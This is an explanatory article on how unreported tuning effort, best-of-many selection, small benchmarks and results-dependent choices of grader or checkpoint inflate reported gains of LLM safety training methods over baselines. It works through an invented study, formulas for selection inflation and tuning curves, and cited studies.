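# Hidden tuning effort and inflated results in evaluations of safety training methods

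## What is compared when a safety training method is tested

Hidden tuning effort is unreported work spent finding good settings for a machine learning method. Researchers usually rank methods by their scores on a shared test. A method can score higher because its authors tried more settings, ran it more often or fixed more of its code than they did for its rivals. Readers who see only the final scores will attribute the advantage to the method itself.

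Safety training methods change a language model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make it behave more safely. Some teach the model to refuse requests for help with a crime, and others try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. A developer who chooses a method based on an inflated comparison may put the weaker safeguard into a product and believe the product is safer than it is.

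### How safety training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. They then modify this base model in a stage called post-training, which includes safety training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, compares the base model to the chassis and engine with which a Formula 1 team starts the year, because it sets most of what the final model can do and post-training brings that out. Two safety methods applied to the same base model therefore have a great deal in common before either begins.

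The simplest kind of post-training is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model sees requests paired with good answers and learns to produce such answers. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gets the answers from the model itself. It puts a sentence before each harmful request saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. It then collects the refusals, discards those that a separate safety classifier rejects, and trains the model on the rest.

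Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, the parameter β controls how closely the model stays to its starting behaviour.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. Researchers treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives every possible response a probability. The policy writes several responses to a request, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that high-reward responses become more likely. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, add up four rewards for each response to a harmful request:

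R = R(reasoning) + α₁ R(harmless) + α₂ R(consistent) + α₃ R(useful)

The terms reward a response for reasoning about whether the request is dangerous, containing nothing harmful, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering constructive advice along with the refusal. Another language model, GPT-4o, grades the responses. The multipliers α₁, α₂ and α₃ determine how much each goal counts, and Sun and colleagues set them to 1 by default.

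Those multipliers and β are hyperparameters, which are settings that the researcher chooses and that training does not learn. A run is one complete training or test. Parts of a run are random, such as the order of the training examples and the responses that the policy samples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so training the same recipe with a new seed gives a somewhat different model.

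### An invented study: 82% against 74%

Suppose a team has a new method for training a model to refuse harmful requests. It needs a baseline to compare the method with, which can be an existing method or an untreated model, and it picks a well-known preference training method. It also needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The team uses 100 harmful requests, and a grader model classifies each response as a refusal or not. The new method scores 82% and the baseline 74%, so the team reports a gain of eight percentage points in the paper's abstract.

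The team did more to reach 82% than the abstract describes. It tried four learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, the model loses abilities it had. The team tried each rate with three data mixes, which had different proportions of harmful and harmless requests, for a total of twelve runs. It didn't know in advance how long to train, so it saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at three points in each run. It scored all 36 checkpoints on the benchmark, picked the best, and repeated that run with four more random seeds. One of those repeats reached 82%.

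While developing its own method, the team changed the prompt format (the template of markers and standing instructions around each request) because some responses were garbled. It also replaced the grader, which had been marking polite refusals as compliance. For the baseline, the team downloaded the published code and ran it once with the published settings.

This story is typical. A method's tuning budget is the number of trials, the computing and the human time used to find settings for it. Here, the new method got sixteen runs and several weeks of attention, while the baseline got one run. The paper reports the learning rate, data mix and training length from the winning run but omits the other fifteen runs.

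### How much two percentages can tell

Even without any search, scores from 100 questions are imprecise. The usual 95% interval runs from about 73% to 89% for a score of 82 out of 100, and from about 64% to 82% for a score of 74. Tests this small are normal in the field. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate language model safety, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) write that safety benchmarks usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and they list papers that used only 40, 50 or 159.

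The two models in the invented study answered the same requests, so they can be compared more precisely on just the requests where they differed. If the new model refused eight requests that the baseline answered, and the baseline refused none that the new model answered, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the new model refused 20 that the baseline answered and the baseline refused 12 that the new model answered, the gap is still eight points, but chance would produce one at least as large about one time in five. Either case could produce the study's two percentages. This calculation accounts only for chance in which requests were tested, because a single run of each method can't show how much the score varies with the random seed.

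The prompt format and the grader can affect test results as much as the safety training does. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against one open model under several configurations that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time, but only 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. They also had two widely used graders judge more than five million responses. The gap between the graders' verdicts varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% across attacks. A team that chooses its grader after seeing the scores can substantially change an eight-point gap between two models without changing either model.

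### What papers report

Papers on refusal training give many of the final values. The table lists what Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report for their own methods.

| Choice | Lee and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Training data | Prompts from an existing safety dataset, answers by the model itself | 1,000 to 15,000 examples, depending on model size |
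| Training length | 3 passes through the data | For the smaller models, until the reward converges, at most 160 steps |
| Main safety grader | Llama-Guard-3 | Llama-Guard |
| Variation between training runs | No error bars, because of the cost | Single scores in the main results |

These values let another team repeat the winning run, but they don't show how the authors chose them. An item on the NeurIPS conference's author checklist asks for both the hyperparameters and how they were chosen. Lee and colleagues answer yes to that item and list the values.

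Cost is a common and fair reason for single runs. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which concerns pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage of training, reports one run per setting and calls this common practice.

Audits of neighbouring fields suggest that papers often do not report the search itself. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) checked papers on models that predict bugs in programs. In 41 of them (73%), the text discussed tuning the paper's own model. Only 14 gave the ranges searched and 4 the best values found, and documentation of baseline tuning was largely missing. A smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), found several papers that gave results for a commercial model without the date of the run, although companies change such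 models over time. This audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because it is described as a pilot and one person scored the papers in a single pass.

### The baseline is a choice too

A baseline has to be trained too, and its results can differ widely between papers. Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both use STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 carefully selected examples, as a baseline. Both teams applied it to the same small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested the results on StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and graded the responses with a version of Llama-Guard. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues report 96% safe responses after STAR-1 training, while the figures of Lee and colleagues come to 23%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures are 99% and 52%.

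Some of this difference must come from the test set-up, because the teams' scores for the untreated models also differ, by about 15 points. The rest presumably comes from the training. Lee and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones, and this may have suited STAR-1 badly. The published scores are not enough to determine the cause, but they do show that "beats STAR-1" can mean very different things in two papers from the same year.

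Lee and colleagues say they kept the original settings for their baselines. This rule is defensible because it prevents a team from weakening a rival method, even by accident. But settings that suited one model and dataset may not suit another, and the team is free to adapt the settings of its new method.

Coding mistakes can also distort the comparison. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks says the mistake he sees most often in empirical alignment research is fine-tuning on whole chat transcripts, which also trains the model to write the user's questions, instead of only on the assistant's replies. He sees it in almost every project he supervises. A team that catches this mistake in its own method, whose outputs it reads every day, may well miss it in a baseline that it runs once.

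### Neighbouring problems

Tuning effort can be hidden without fraud. In the invented study, the grader did count 82 refusals, and the team may have regarded the fifteen other runs as ordinary development work. Even a large search is not hidden if the authors describe it.

Training on the test data is a different fault, in which benchmark questions or close copies of them get into the training set and the model scores well because it was trained on them. Beyer and colleagues warn that this makes models trained on attacks (adversarially trained models) look more robust than they are. In the invented study, no benchmark question entered the training data, and the benchmark influenced the final model only through the team's choice of checkpoint.

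A test can also measure the wrong thing, even when every method has been tuned fairly. DirectRefusal, another of the baselines in *ThinkSafe*, trains a model to refuse immediately, without reasoning about the request. On the smallest model that Lee and colleagues tested, it cut harmful responses on StrongReject from 66% to 12%, well below the 34% of their own method. But it also made the model refuse 84% of harmless requests. DirectRefusal would still rank first on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

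### Selected noise and unequal effort

The eight points in the invented study could have come about in two different ways, even if the new method is no better than the old one.

Suppose that both methods would average 76% over many fresh runs and fresh questions. With 100 questions, luck alone moves a score by about four points in either direction, and often by more. The baseline had one try and scored slightly low, while the new method had dozens of tries and the team kept the highest score. The gap is then noise that the team selected, usually without meaning to. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of privacy-protecting training methods, simulated the deliberate version, which it calls seed hacking. The researchers took 500 runs of one image classifier that differed only in the seed, picked favourable ones to represent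 a "proposed method", and drew three at random from the same 500 to represent the "baseline". Any advantage of the proposed method therefore came only from how the runs were chosen.

Suppose instead that the search found settings that reliably improve the new method. At the best learning rate and data mix, it refuses 82% of harmful requests, and it does so again with another seed. The baseline refuses 74% at its published settings but would also reach 82% at a better learning rate. The new method's gain is then real, but it comes from the extra tuning. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that baselines that did not go through the same selection procedure may be weak, which can make the new method's apparent benefit misleading. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, adds that researchers often tune the algorithms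 they favour to get the best possible result, and that a large computing budget lets them do this for any algorithm they like.

If the gain was noise picked out by selecting the best result, a developer who adopts the winning settings gets no benefit. If the gain came from unequal tuning effort, the developer gets a safer model but wrongly believes that the new method was necessary. Two checks help distinguish these cases.

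| Source of the eight points | Rerun of both methods with fresh seeds and questions | Same search for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Selected noise | Gap mostly disappears | Gap mostly disappears |
| Unequal effort | Gap remains | Gap mostly disappears |
| A better method | Gap remains | Gap remains |

A successful rerun does not show that the method caused the gap, because extra tuning effort could also have caused it. Giving the baseline an equal search closes the gap whether it came from noise or from tuning effort, because the baseline then gets its share of lucky scores too. A single gap can come partly from noise, partly from tuning effort and partly from the method, and both checks are needed to separate them.

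### What a reader would need to know

For the invented study, a reader would want to know how many settings and seeds the team tried for each method, including abandoned ones, and the score of every run. The reader would also have to know which questions the team used to choose the winner, and whether it then scored that winner on a held-out test that had played no part in any choice. The reader would also need to know when and why the grader changed, and to see the answers to each question, which would show whether the split was 8 against 0 or 20 against 12.

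*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares a method that trains a model by removing weights with a baseline of ordinary fine-tuning. To make sure they had not under-tuned the baseline, the researchers varied its learning rate and, in reinforcement learning, also the penalty for drifting from the original model. None of these settings changed the result of the comparison. The researchers also report the scores for every setting of their own method. On a test of school mathematics, all twelve settings scored between 82.0% and 83.6%, so choosing the best one could not have raised the method's score much.

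*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), on preference training, goes into similar detail. The researchers tried four learning rates, two values of β and four dataset sizes, kept the best checkpoint, and tested the same number of settings for each dataset they compared. They then ran the best configuration with five seeds and reported the highest score, following the team behind Tülu 3, an open model they use for comparison. That score is probably somewhat inflated, but readers can allow for this because the paper discloses the five seeds.

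## How picking the best of many tries inflates a score

The team in the invented study reported the highest score from its sixteen runs, and luck moved each run's score by about four points. Selection inflation is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates what the chosen setting would score on a fresh test. A short calculation gives its average size.

### Equal settings and independent errors

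Suppose a researcher tries k equally good settings. Each would average μ over endless fresh tests, but on any one test it scores μ plus an error. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Score number i is then μ + s·Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest score is μ plus s times the largest Zᵢ, so the average inflation is s·c(k), where c(k) is the expected value of the largest of k standard normal draws.

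The largest draw is below z only if all k draws are below z. One draw falls below z with probability Φ(z), so all k do with probability Φ(z)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging z over that density gives

c(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve itself. A computer evaluates the integral easily.

For a test with N pass-or-fail questions and a true pass rate p, s is √(p(1 − p)/N). If the true pass rate is 50%, s is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.5 points with 10,000.

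| Settings tried (k) | c(k) | Inflation on 100 questions | Inflation on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 1.3 points |

A team that tests 20 settings on 100 questions, each with a true rate of 50%, should expect the best one to score about 59%. Five tries produce almost half as much inflation as a hundred, so even a modest search can noticeably inflate a score. A baseline that gets a single run has no such inflation, so all of the new method's inflation looks like an advantage over the baseline.

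In the invented study, both methods might have had a true rate of 76%, which makes s about 4.3 points. The best of sixteen independent runs would then be inflated by about 7.5 points, nearly the entire reported gap.

### Why shared errors shrink the figure

The sixteen runs were not independent, though. They started from the same base model and answered the same 100 requests, so most of them probably refused many of the same ones. Picking the best run inflates the score only through luck that differs between runs. If the test happens to contain many easy requests, every score will be too high, but picking the best run doesn't add to that error because no run gains an advantage over the others.

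Saved answers show how much luck differs between settings. Suppose any two settings get different verdicts on a share d of the questions. If their true rates are equal, the difference between their scores has variance d/N. Each setting contributes half of that variance, so the standard deviation of the luck specific to each setting is √(d/(2N)), and the expected inflation is c(k)·√(d/(2N)). Two unrelated settings with true rates of 50% disagree on half the questions, and for them the formula gives the same figures as before. The table shows the inflation for the best of 20 settings.

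| Questions | Verdicts differ on 50% | Verdicts differ on 20% | Verdicts differ on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 points | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of result for public leaderboards, where the entries are different models. They proved that when the models are equally good, the winner's score is inflated by about δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ is the expected largest value of a set of correlated normal errors. Halving the inflation therefore takes about four times as many tasks. To estimate the inflation on real leaderboards, they repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full test.

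Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the top 13 of its 173 entries. Thirteen equally good entries with independent errors would give about 3 points, so the lower estimate must reflect overlap in the tasks they solve and some real differences between them. Even 0.9 points matters on this benchmark, because its record rose 13 times in 2025 and seven of those rises were smaller than that.

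These estimates cover only the luck of which tasks are on the test. Xu and colleagues did not regenerate any answers, and random seeds in training runs add another source of luck.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that, in most cases of interest, no estimator of the best option's true score is unbiased, but a researcher can still choose the direction of the bias. Scoring the winner on a held-out test gives a fair estimate of that winner's true score. If anything, it underestimates the best available setting, because noise may have led the researcher to pick a worse one. A winner that still beats the baseline on such a test is much more convincing.

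### Search also finds better settings

Assuming that all settings are equally good helps isolate the effect of luck, but in practice a learning rate can be plainly wrong, and searching corrects it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both luck and real improvement in an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used two automatic tuners to search for good prompts for eleven open models, on mathematics and law questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. They then scored each shortlist of prompts on separate questions and compared several ways of reporting the result.

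In each of the four combinations of subject and tuner, the highest score on those questions averaged between 1.0 and 3.1 points above its reference value. Luck explains only part of this gap, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted average over the shortlist, and a prompt that really is better than the rest also scores above it.

Another of their reporting rules helps separate selection inflation from the chosen prompt's real advantage. It picks the best prompt on one part of the questions, scores it on the other part, and averages over repeated splits. Under this rule, the excess was 0.1 to 2.3 points. The difference between the two rules is 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations, which is a rough estimate of the selection inflation. The remaining excess is roughly the real advantage of the chosen prompt over a typical one on the shortlist. With the random-search tuner on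 mathematics, this advantage was much larger than the inflation.

### The tuning curve

A real gain from search doesn't show that a method is better than its rival, because the rival might have gained as much from the same search. A tuning curve shows a method's expected best score as a function of k, the number of settings tried. The curve is high and flat for a method that works well at almost any setting, but starts low and climbs for one that needs careful tuning.

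Repeating a whole search many times to measure the curve would be expensive. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a way to estimate it from a single search. The researcher tries n settings at random, records every score, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to vₙ. A random setting scores at most vᵢ with an estimated probability of i/n, so the best of k settings does with probability (i/n)ᵏ. The chance that the best score is exactly vᵢ is the difference between neighbouring values, which gives the estimate

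V(k) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ]

This example uses two invented methods with five recorded trials each. Method A is easy to tune and scored 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. Method B is sensitive to its settings and scored 40, 55, 68, 76 and 80. The last two columns use a corrected formula, explained below.

| Settings tried (k) | A, original estimate | B, original estimate | A, corrected estimate | B, corrected estimate |
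|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 63.8 | 72.0 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 80.0 |

A leads by eight points when each method gets one try, but B leads by at least four when each gets five, so neither method is better in general. A paper that gave B five tries and A one would report 80 for B and roughly 72 for A. A paper that gave A five tries and B one would report 74 for A and roughly 64 for B.

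Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network did for larger budgets.

They also used the curve to estimate tuning effort that other papers had not reported. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, they needed about 55 trials and 18 days of processor time before the expected best score matched the published one. The original paper described no such search. The BiDAF team may have done one, or they may have known from experience which settings to try, and the curve cannot show which.

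### Disputes about the estimate

The original formula is biased downward, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. The term (i/n)ᵏ treats the k tries as draws from the recorded scores with replacement. The same record can come up twice, so a budget of five usually contains fewer than five different settings. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over every possible group of k different records:

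U(k) = Σ vᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the invented example, the original formula puts A ahead at k = 2, while the corrected one puts B ahead. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation based on real tuning results for two document classifiers. With 25 recorded trials, the original formula on average favoured the wrong classifier for budgets of 20 to 25. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way of putting error bars on the curve by resampling the recorded scores. At a budget of 20, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

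Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who had proposed the original formula, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that the corrected formula is unbiased but showed that its estimates vary more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the original formula had a lower average squared error. They also drew small searches of 15 to 30 trials from a pool of 100 real trials for each of two classifiers, and the corrected formula picked the worse classifier more often than the original did.

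For a reader of a safety paper, this choice of formula matters less than the number of trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two different samples of 25 trials from the same document classification data. One sample suggested that the more complex classifier eventually overtakes the simpler one, and the other suggested that it never does. The difference between the two formulas was small by comparison. Lourie and colleagues then derived confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, by bounding the probability that a single trial scores at most v and raising those bounds to the power k. With 48 trials per model, the bands were narrow enough to separate two versions of the language model DeBERTa at every budget. A reader could conclude very little from five trials, as in the invented example.

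A tuning curve also depends on the range of settings searched. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared Adam, a popular algorithm for updating a network's weights, with simpler alternatives on an image task. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's update rule that researchers often leave at its default, the difference disappeared. The confidence intervals in the first experiment did not reflect this possibility, because they describe only the variation within one chosen range.

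Finally, the curve rises even when all settings are equally good, because the expected best score increases by s·c(k), or about nine points for 20 tries on 100 questions. A rising curve can therefore mean that a method benefits from tuning or that the test is noisy. To tell which, the researcher has to score the chosen settings on held-out questions as well. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, plotted both scores for automatic searches on a dataset of about 49,000 records. They chose settings by accuracy on 500 records, and that accuracy kept climbing after the accuracy on some 47,000 unseen records had levelled off.

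### The evidence from reused test sets

Two large studies looked for inflated scores on the most heavily used tests in machine learning and found little inflation, even though those scores should be badly inflated if picking winners has this much effect.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been competing for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. When they ran a wide range of published models on the new sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

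The pattern across models suggests that those drops have a cause other than inflation, even though they look like it. The models ranked in almost the same order on the new tests as on the old ones. Each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the later gains had come from tuning to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

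Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they selected images that human labellers recognised more readily, the average change in ImageNet accuracy went from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 2. They acknowledge that their design can't rule out a loss from test reuse if it is about the same for every model.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each contest's test examples at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest and can tune to them. The private scores decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. A public score higher than the private one is a sign of inflation.

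The most popular contest drew about 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points in either direction. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest, the average difference was at most about one point. Five contests had larger gaps. One did not split its test data randomly, and the other four had very little of it: one had 90 public examples, one drew all its examples from seven people, and two had private tests of 209 and 100 examples. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers, partly because the gaps shrank among the very best entries, and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

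This is good evidence that reusing a large test does little harm, and the calculation for equal settings predicts the same. One of the largest contests had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test examples, with accuracies around 55%. That makes s about 0.2 points and c(k) about 4, so even if all the submissions had been equally good and independent, the best score would be inflated by only about 0.8 points. On the 50,000 images of the original ImageNet test, the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 0.6 points. The models that Recht and colleagues compared ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so inflation of that size could hardly change their order.

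Safety tests are much smaller, with 100 to 500 prompts. Going from 59,657 examples to 100 makes s about 24 times as large, while going from 24,532 tries to 20 only halves c(k), because c(k) grows so slowly. The inflation is therefore about eleven times as large, at the nine points calculated earlier, so having few training runs is a weak protection. The contests that Roelofs and colleagues treated as outliers are the most similar to safety evaluations in test size.

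An average over thousands of Kaggle submissions is a poor guide to how much luck raised the best score, and the best score is what a paper reports. Kaggle also keeps a private test that no entrant can influence, whereas a safety team often chooses its own settings, questions and grader, then reports the same score it used to make those choices.

Part of the objection does carry over. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which helps a test set stay reliable through more reuse. Versions of one language model trained with slightly different settings are probably similar too. If their verdicts differ on 5% to 20% of the questions, the best score among 20 versions is inflated by 3 to 6 points on a 100-question test and by 1 to 3 points on a 500-question test. That could account for much of an eight-point gap, but not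 of a forty-point gap.

Experiments on small tests have measured inflation of this size. Schröder and colleagues ran automatic searches on 64 datasets, trying 250 configurations in each search and choosing the best on at most 500 examples. They repeated every search 100 times. Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, overstated the chosen configuration's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on two-class tasks and 2.9 points on tasks with more classes. The median was 2.3 points for both. On the dataset of 49,000 records, the overstatement was 2.2 points, about half what the formula for equal and independent settings gives.

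Their results also suggest that a large test set protects less well against overstatement when each choice depends on earlier results. With random search, the overstatement shrank as they enlarged the set used for choosing. With Bayesian optimization, it shrank more slowly, and at 5,000 examples it was 3.3 times as large as with random search on the same dataset. A researcher who looks at each result before deciding what to change next works more like Bayesian optimization than random search.

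## Choices that depend on how the data look

The formula for selection inflation depends on k, the number of settings a team tried. Some choices raise a score without adding to k. A team may run a single analysis and report it in full, but would have run a different one if the results had been different. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) described this problem in psychology, where researchers usually judge a result by its p-value.

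A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. If they choose the test before seeing the data, they will therefore get a false positive in 5% of studies where there is no real effect.

### One analysis out of many possible ones

Gelman and Loken's argument runs as follows.

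1. A p-value describes how often chance would produce such a result across all the data sets that could have turned up, including those the researcher never saw.
2. That frequency depends on what the researcher would have done with each of those data sets.
3. One scientific hypothesis usually fits many statistical tests. If a theory predicts that context affects people's answers, an effect in men only, in women only or in both could each count as support.
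4. Researchers usually settle the details after seeing the data, and choose what then looks most sensible.
5. With different data, they would have run a different test, which would have had its own chance of giving a significant result.

It follows that the whole procedure can produce false positives more than 5% of the time, even if the researcher ran only one test.

Their examples include two studies from the same journal in the same year. One reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and the other that fertility changed women's political and religious views. The first team compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. If the days that the second team left out had obscured the first team's pattern, the first team could have used the second team's rule and truthfully said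 that it was following the literature.

The first team replied that it had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe this, but point out that the hypothesis did not specify which days or colours to compare. They have more sympathy for another possible reply, that a paper should report what the researchers found. But a researcher who takes that position has to give up the usual meaning of the p-value.

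The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what a team would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken infer it from the variety of choices in similar studies and the lack of a preregistered plan. They say the problem is minor when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Safety tests with a hundred prompts and an eight-point gap don't meet those conditions.

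### Forking paths, p-hacking and open search

Choices about which data to exclude, what to measure and which comparison to make are called researcher degrees of freedom. Deliberately trying many of them and reporting the best result is p-hacking, or fishing. Gelman and Loken came to regret such terms, because researchers who know they did not fish may conclude they have no problem.

| Procedure | What a safety team would do |
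|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Name the benchmark, checkpoint and grader before training, then score once |
| Forking paths | Look at the answers, pick the grader that seems most sensible, then score once |
| p-hacking | Score with five graders and report only the most favourable score |
| Open search | Score with five graders and report all five scores |

Readers can correct for a search that a team discloses, and an honest team can admit to p-hacking. But a team whose choice of analysis depended on how the data looked may sincerely and accurately report that it ran only one analysis.

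### Why nobody can count the paths

If a researcher runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. For five tests, that is 23%.

Choosing what to test after looking at the data can produce extra false positives even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good models on five unrelated sets of questions, looks at the five gaps, and tests only the largest. If all five sets measure the gap with the same precision, the largest gap also has the smallest p-value. The single test will therefore give a false positive 23% of the time, the same as the chance of getting at least one false positive from testing all five.

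Real forking paths can't be counted so simply, because the possible analyses overlap. A researcher might test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of questions and stop at the first significant result. The false-positive rate is about 14%, since each test reuses the earlier questions. For any five tests at that level, the rate can't exceed 25%. But in practice nobody knows how many other tests the researcher would have considered, or which data would have led to each one. Some choices do no harm. For example, a team that removes garbled answers without knowing which model wrote them can't favour either model by doing so.

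### A chain of choices in a safety study

Machine learning papers often report no p-values, but the same reasoning applies to a gap between two scores. Suppose a team makes five choices while comparing its new refusal training with a baseline.

The new method leads by six points on one benchmark and by one point on another. The second benchmark contains some ambiguous requests, so the team reports the first in its abstract. If the gaps had been reversed, the team might have noticed that the first benchmark is old and that its questions have probably leaked into training data.

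When the score drops at the last checkpoint, a team might use the one before it and explain that the model had trained for too long. If the score had risen, the last checkpoint would have been the obvious choice.

The new model's score is still disappointing, so the team reads the answers the grader marked as harmful. It finds polite refusals among them and replaces the grader. This corrects a real error, but the team never looks for the opposite error, harmful answers marked as refusals.

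The gap is unclear after three seeds, so the team runs a fourth and a fifth, and stops when the gap looks convincing. The team would have stopped at three seeds if the gap had been clear by then.

Finally, one run scores far below the others. The team searches that run's code for a bug, finds that it skipped a data file, and discards the run. The team does not check whether the high-scoring runs skipped a file too.

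Each choice has a good reason, but together they favour the new method. To estimate the effect of the last one, suppose a team looks for a bug only when a run scores below the method's true average, always finds one, and keeps the rerun whatever it scores. In half of such studies the first run stands, and the team could truthfully report that it did only one run. If scores are normally distributed, these first runs are 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. The reruns are right on average, so the reported score is 0.4 standard deviations too high overall, or 1.6 points if the standard deviation is four points.

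Small gains also add up. Suppose each of the five choices has two options, and each option shifts the gap by its own random amount, with a standard deviation of two points. By the best-of-k formula, a team that always takes the more favourable option gains 1.1 points per choice on average, or 5.6 points in all. Real teams are less consistent, so they would gain less.

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists more than forty practices that can mislead readers but fall short of fraud. Its main categories are contamination (test material reaches the model), cherry-picking (researchers choose conditions that flatter their method) and misreporting. If the team had made the five choices to raise the score, most of them would be cherry-picking. A team can use the list to check its own work, but a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't tell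 which choices depended on the results.

### How much the grader can matter

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured the effect of one such choice. She took 500 coding and mathematics prompts with fixed answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Using eight versions of its instructions, GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. The versions differed in the criteria, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether it received a description of the task.

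GPT-4.1 mini scored between 49.4 and 53.9, where 50 is a tie. It came out ahead under all four versions of the instructions that asked for reasoning and marginally behind under all four that asked only for a verdict. The verdict-only versions also left out some other instructions, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. A researcher could still determine which model came out ahead by choosing between plausible instructions.

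Rerunning the judge with the same instructions moved the total score by only about one point, but it changed the outcome on 21% of prompts. A team that reruns its grader because some verdicts look odd will see many verdicts change, and may mistake the changes for corrections.

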